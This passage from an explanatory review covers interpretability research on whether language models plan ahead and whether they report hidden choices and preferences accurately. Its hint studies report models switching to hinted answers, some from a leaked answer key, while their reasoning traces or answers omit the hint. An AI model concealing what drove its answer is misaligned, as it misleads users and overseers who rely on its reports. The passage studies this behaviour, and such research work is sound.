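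The more sensitive test also counts very short plans. A line that has reached "in golden" favours *light* as its last word, even if the model considered the rhyme only a word or two before the end. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B account for most of the steering effect, and that these heads usually influence word choice only towards the end of the line. This fits the late rhyming and local phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. The experiments suggest that many models prepare a few words ahead, but they give little evidence that small models choose a rhyme at the start of a line and build the whole line around it.

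The models also differ in how specific their plans are. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words, such as *rabbit*. In the open models, steering worked well for a sound but less well for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in *night* instead of *light*, or the reverse, they changed the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Word-level plans may develop in larger models, but one closed model is not enough evidence of a trend.

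### How far ahead, and how many options

Rhymes and articles each test for one expected word. Ustaomeroglu and four co-authors, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead measured how strongly a model's activations before it answers are related to those at later positions. They trained a separate network to compress each block of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then counted which codes occurred together. From the counts, they calculated the mutual information between two sets of codes:

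I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs. If the codes are unrelated, the result is zero. If there are two equally common codes and the later code always matches the earlier one, the result is log 2, or one bit.

The researchers applied this to an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and ordinary text. When a task required looking further ahead, the activations before the answer shared information with positions well beyond the next token. When only local grammar mattered, they shared information mainly with the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them slightly less short-sighted. The amount of information the activations kept about unused correct answers varied with task difficulty and model quality.

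This method can detect a relationship without having to guess which word the model is planning. But the researchers do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment. The prompt influences both the early and the late activations, so they can be related even if the early ones do not cause the late ones. Information about a second valid path also doesn't show that the model weighed it against the first.

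### What a probe, a steering vector and a patch establish

A linear probe can establish that information is present in a model's activations, but Hanna and Ameisen showed that this may be weak evidence that the model uses it. They prompted models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained a small probe (slightly more complex than a linear one) to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers, where 1 is perfect. But when they replaced the activations at that position with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time. This shows that the information the probe detected was not enough to determine the animal, but it does not exclude a plan spread over several positions, because the models still had access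 to the rest of the original prompt.

An effective steering vector shows that moving the activations in a certain direction predictably changes the output. The vector is an average over many examples, so the details of individual lines largely cancel out, which makes it easier to say what the direction represents. However, steering puts the model in an artificial state, often stronger than any it would produce itself, and the model may respond through a route that it does not normally use.

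Patching inserts activations that the model produced in a different context. If the output follows the inserted activations, they contain enough information to redirect the model from that position and layer. To check that disruption alone did not cause the effect, Ma and Rui inserted zeros, or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. In both cases, the model produced the new rhyme very rarely, if ever. But a patch copies everything stored at a position, so patching alone does not show which part of that information mattered.

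A successful patch also does not show that the model needs the information at that position. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later words from attending to the end of the first line. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, and failed only when they blocked both. The copy of the rhyme at the line break can therefore guide the second line, but the model can rhyme without it.

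## Asking a model to report a choice it has not written down

Researchers can ask a model what it has chosen, or why, instead of searching its activations for a planned word. The replies can be accurate, but a model can confirm a choice that it never made. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number and then asked whether each candidate was the number. Most of the models almost always answered no. Models did better at describing preferences that researchers had trained into them. Researchers disagree about whether such reports draw on the computation behind the model's decisions.

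### Thinking of a number

The researchers told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. They then supplied the model's reply, a statement that it had thought of a number, and asked a single question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, in a new conversation each time.

Suppose a player picks the number i with probability P(i) and always answers honestly. The player answers yes to i only after picking i, so

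P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(1) + … + P(10) = 1

The rates of yes answers still sum to 1 if the player favours some numbers. Someone who picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest will answer yes to 7 in 60% of games, yes to 3 in 40%, and no to every other number.

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the three versions of GPT-4o. The figure for o1-mini is −0.005, which must be a mistake, because probabilities can't be negative. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

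A sum close to 1 can be a coincidence. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 when choosing from ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. With three numbers, it answered yes to about two of them on average, although it could have picked only one.

### Where a hidden choice could come from

A sum far from 1 shows that the model either did not choose a number or did not answer honestly. Huang and colleagues think that the models had not chosen a number and instead judged how likely a guess was to be right. With ten numbers, "no" is the right answer 90% of the time.

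However, the test can't detect a new choice in each game, because the set-up doesn't allow one. A standard language model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, and randomness enters only when the software draws a token. All the conversations were identical until the final question, so if the activations represented a chosen number before then, it was the same number every time. A model that always chose 7 would pass the test, but so would a model that had not chosen a number and tended to answer yes when asked about 7.

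*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this argument and adds a control. Shkolnikov had Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. In the control, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The control shows that the models understood the question and could stick to a choice, but not that they could hold one in their activations alone, because they could look it up in the prompt.

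A reasoning model could avoid the problem by writing a number in its hidden trace and consulting it later. Because the reply was scripted, the reasoning models could not do this before they saw the question, so their low sums are not evidence that they would fail in an ordinary conversation.

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o completed only 13.5% of these games without contradicting itself. The researchers attribute the failures to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they named the object at every step, the model still avoided contradictions in only 21% of games, or 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings. Most of the failures must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

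Another experiment used a number trick, in which the model imagines four numbers and rearranges them over several steps. If it follows the steps correctly, the last remaining number matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded more than 26% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 attempts. R1 could have invented the four numbers after the last question and worked through the whole trick in its written reasoning, so its success doesn't show that it had chosen them at the start.

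### Guesses that become easier to predict

A model may lean towards certain later outputs without having settled on them. To measure this, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, 60 in a row. Each model produced 69 such lists, each with a different starting height, and the software always picked the most probable token. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the heights from activations earlier in the list. They measured the fit as

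R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect fit scores 1, and a regression that does no better than the average scores 0.

The activations predicted the next few heights much better than distant ones, but the fit improved as the list grew. For heights eight tokens ahead, the third guess after the current one, R² rose to nearly 0.8 in Llama and close to 1 in Qwen.

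Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(continuation given the prompt) ∝ P(prompt given the continuation) × P(continuation)

The last term is the model's general expectation about lists of this kind, and the term before it measures how well the prompt fits a particular continuation. The researchers argue that a prompt written by a person differs from the text that models produce, so many continuations fit it about equally well and the general expectation has the most influence. As the model adds its own numbers to the context, fewer continuations fit and the plan stops changing. Activations near the start are therefore poor predictors, because they reflect a plan that soon changes.

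Repetition could produce the same result. A model that always picks the most probable token can fall into a repeating pattern, which makes later numbers easy to predict even if the model hasn't planned them. The regressions were also fitted to only 69 lists, with thousands of activation values per position, and the paper describes no test on lists left out of the fitting. The high R² values may therefore be partly due to overfitting, though overfitting less obviously explains why they rise along the list.

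A second experiment tested the claim about the model's own text more directly. The models continued a list of 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, then continued a list made up only of their own numbers. If the theory is right, the first new number should be less biased the second time. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the random list and 9.4 after its own. Llama's two results differed significantly for five of the seven means tested, but the second was closer to the true mean for only three of those five. Qwen's results did not differ significantly for any mean. Together, these results support the theory only weakly.

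### Preferences that the experimenter assigned

When a model explains an ordinary decision, nobody knows the true reason, so the explanation can't be checked. If it says it chose a flat for its natural light, that sounds plausible because most people like light, whether or not light affected the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by giving models randomly chosen preferences.

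They invented 100 buyers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. Each buyer had five weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here w is a weight and a is an attribute rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the flats are otherwise equal. A flat with a rescaled ceiling height of 0.9 and floor area of 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he chooses the first.

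The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each buyer, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute.

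| Correlation between stated weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' statements with the weights that the fine-tuned models used. It shows that common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights, as expected when a buyer is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because no conversation contained both choices and a report.

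For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The training therefore improved the models' reports of weights they had never seen stated. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

The models also made decisions for 100 new buyers, using the preferences they already had. After the training, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is useful evidence that the training generalised, but the weights here were not random, so common sense could have influenced both the choices and the reports. The models may also have become better at expressing a preference as a number between −100 and 100.

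### Hints that change the answer

A hint in the prompt is another known cause. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used such cues to show that models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases, and those of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

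*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. A second method, combining a keyword search with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

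| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden answer key lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The marking software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

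The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, rarely changed the answer, and it added no text for the keyword search to look for.

The methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the methods define acknowledgement differently. Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the keyword search counted any mention of an expert's opinion. Many traces that fail Sonnet's standard therefore probably mention the professor. The definition may also partly explain why R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, though Young's hints were also more explicit.

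A keyword search found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) interprets this gap as a large-scale divergence between traces and answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers, but a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

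An unmentioned hint does not make the whole trace misleading, according to Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a trace is a compressed account and may just be incomplete. When they collected many traces for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. But if each trace mentions the hint with probability q, the chance that at least one of k does is

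1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.13 and k = 16, this is 89%, so a model that mentions the hint only about one time in eight would produce much the same result. The experiment shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but it gives little reason to trust a trace that leaves the professor out.

Their other experiment separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning trace. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises it to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the trace the model wrote with the hint raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. In three small models, traces that a judge model classified as not mentioning the professor had a positive indirect effect on every set of questions. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the effect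 was negative for hints given as an answer key.

The positive effects show that these traces contributed to the answer rather than merely justifying it. They also show how a trace can mislead a reader. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, that argument can lead the model to choose C and convince the reader without revealing why it was one-sided. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the judge model was often wrong, so some of the traces in this experiment may have mentioned the professor.

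### Access to the computation, or inference

Mentioning a hint requires no special self-knowledge, since anyone who reads the prompt can see the hint and guess its effect. A model would have privileged access if it had information about its own processing that an outside observer couldn't work out from its behaviour. In a study by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. Siyuan Song and colleagues later tested models' judgements about language and found that a model's advantage in reporting on itself mostly disappeared once they accounted for how similar the models were.

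The reports of assigned preferences are harder to classify. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models need privileged access to describe tendencies acquired in fine-tuning, such as a taste for risk. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, since training on the choices might have created a separate tendency to give matching reports without introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls their study's result the most carefully controlled positive one, but notes that it concerns stable traits and not the computation in a single forward pass.

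A further problem is that a model could learn from 50 of Macbeth's choices that he likes high ceilings, just as it learns facts about real people, and use this fact both to choose for him and to describe his taste. An outside observer could estimate the same weights from the same choices. Training a second model on the first one's choices and comparing their reports would show whether the first had any advantage over an outside observer.

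Looking inside the network can at least show whether decisions and reports share a source. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All sizes learned to choose correctly, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately, late in training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports.

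When the researchers removed the new training layer by layer, they also found that preferences in the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than in the first version. They suggest that the layers that put preferences into words can use only what earlier layers have already computed, much as a model can work out the bridge entity in a two-hop question too late to use it. This explanation is supported by the finding that training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B made its reports much more accurate.

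Atkinson and colleagues then taught both versions of the 32B model about new buyers, one at a time, and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for decisions and which for reports. Across 32 buyers, the average similarity between the two patterns of importance was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In a causal test, they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

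This is good evidence that accurate reports can have the same source as the decisions they describe. However, all the accurate models came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the amount of previous training may explain some of the difference. The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Some models reported accurately despite low similarity, and the researchers suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe.
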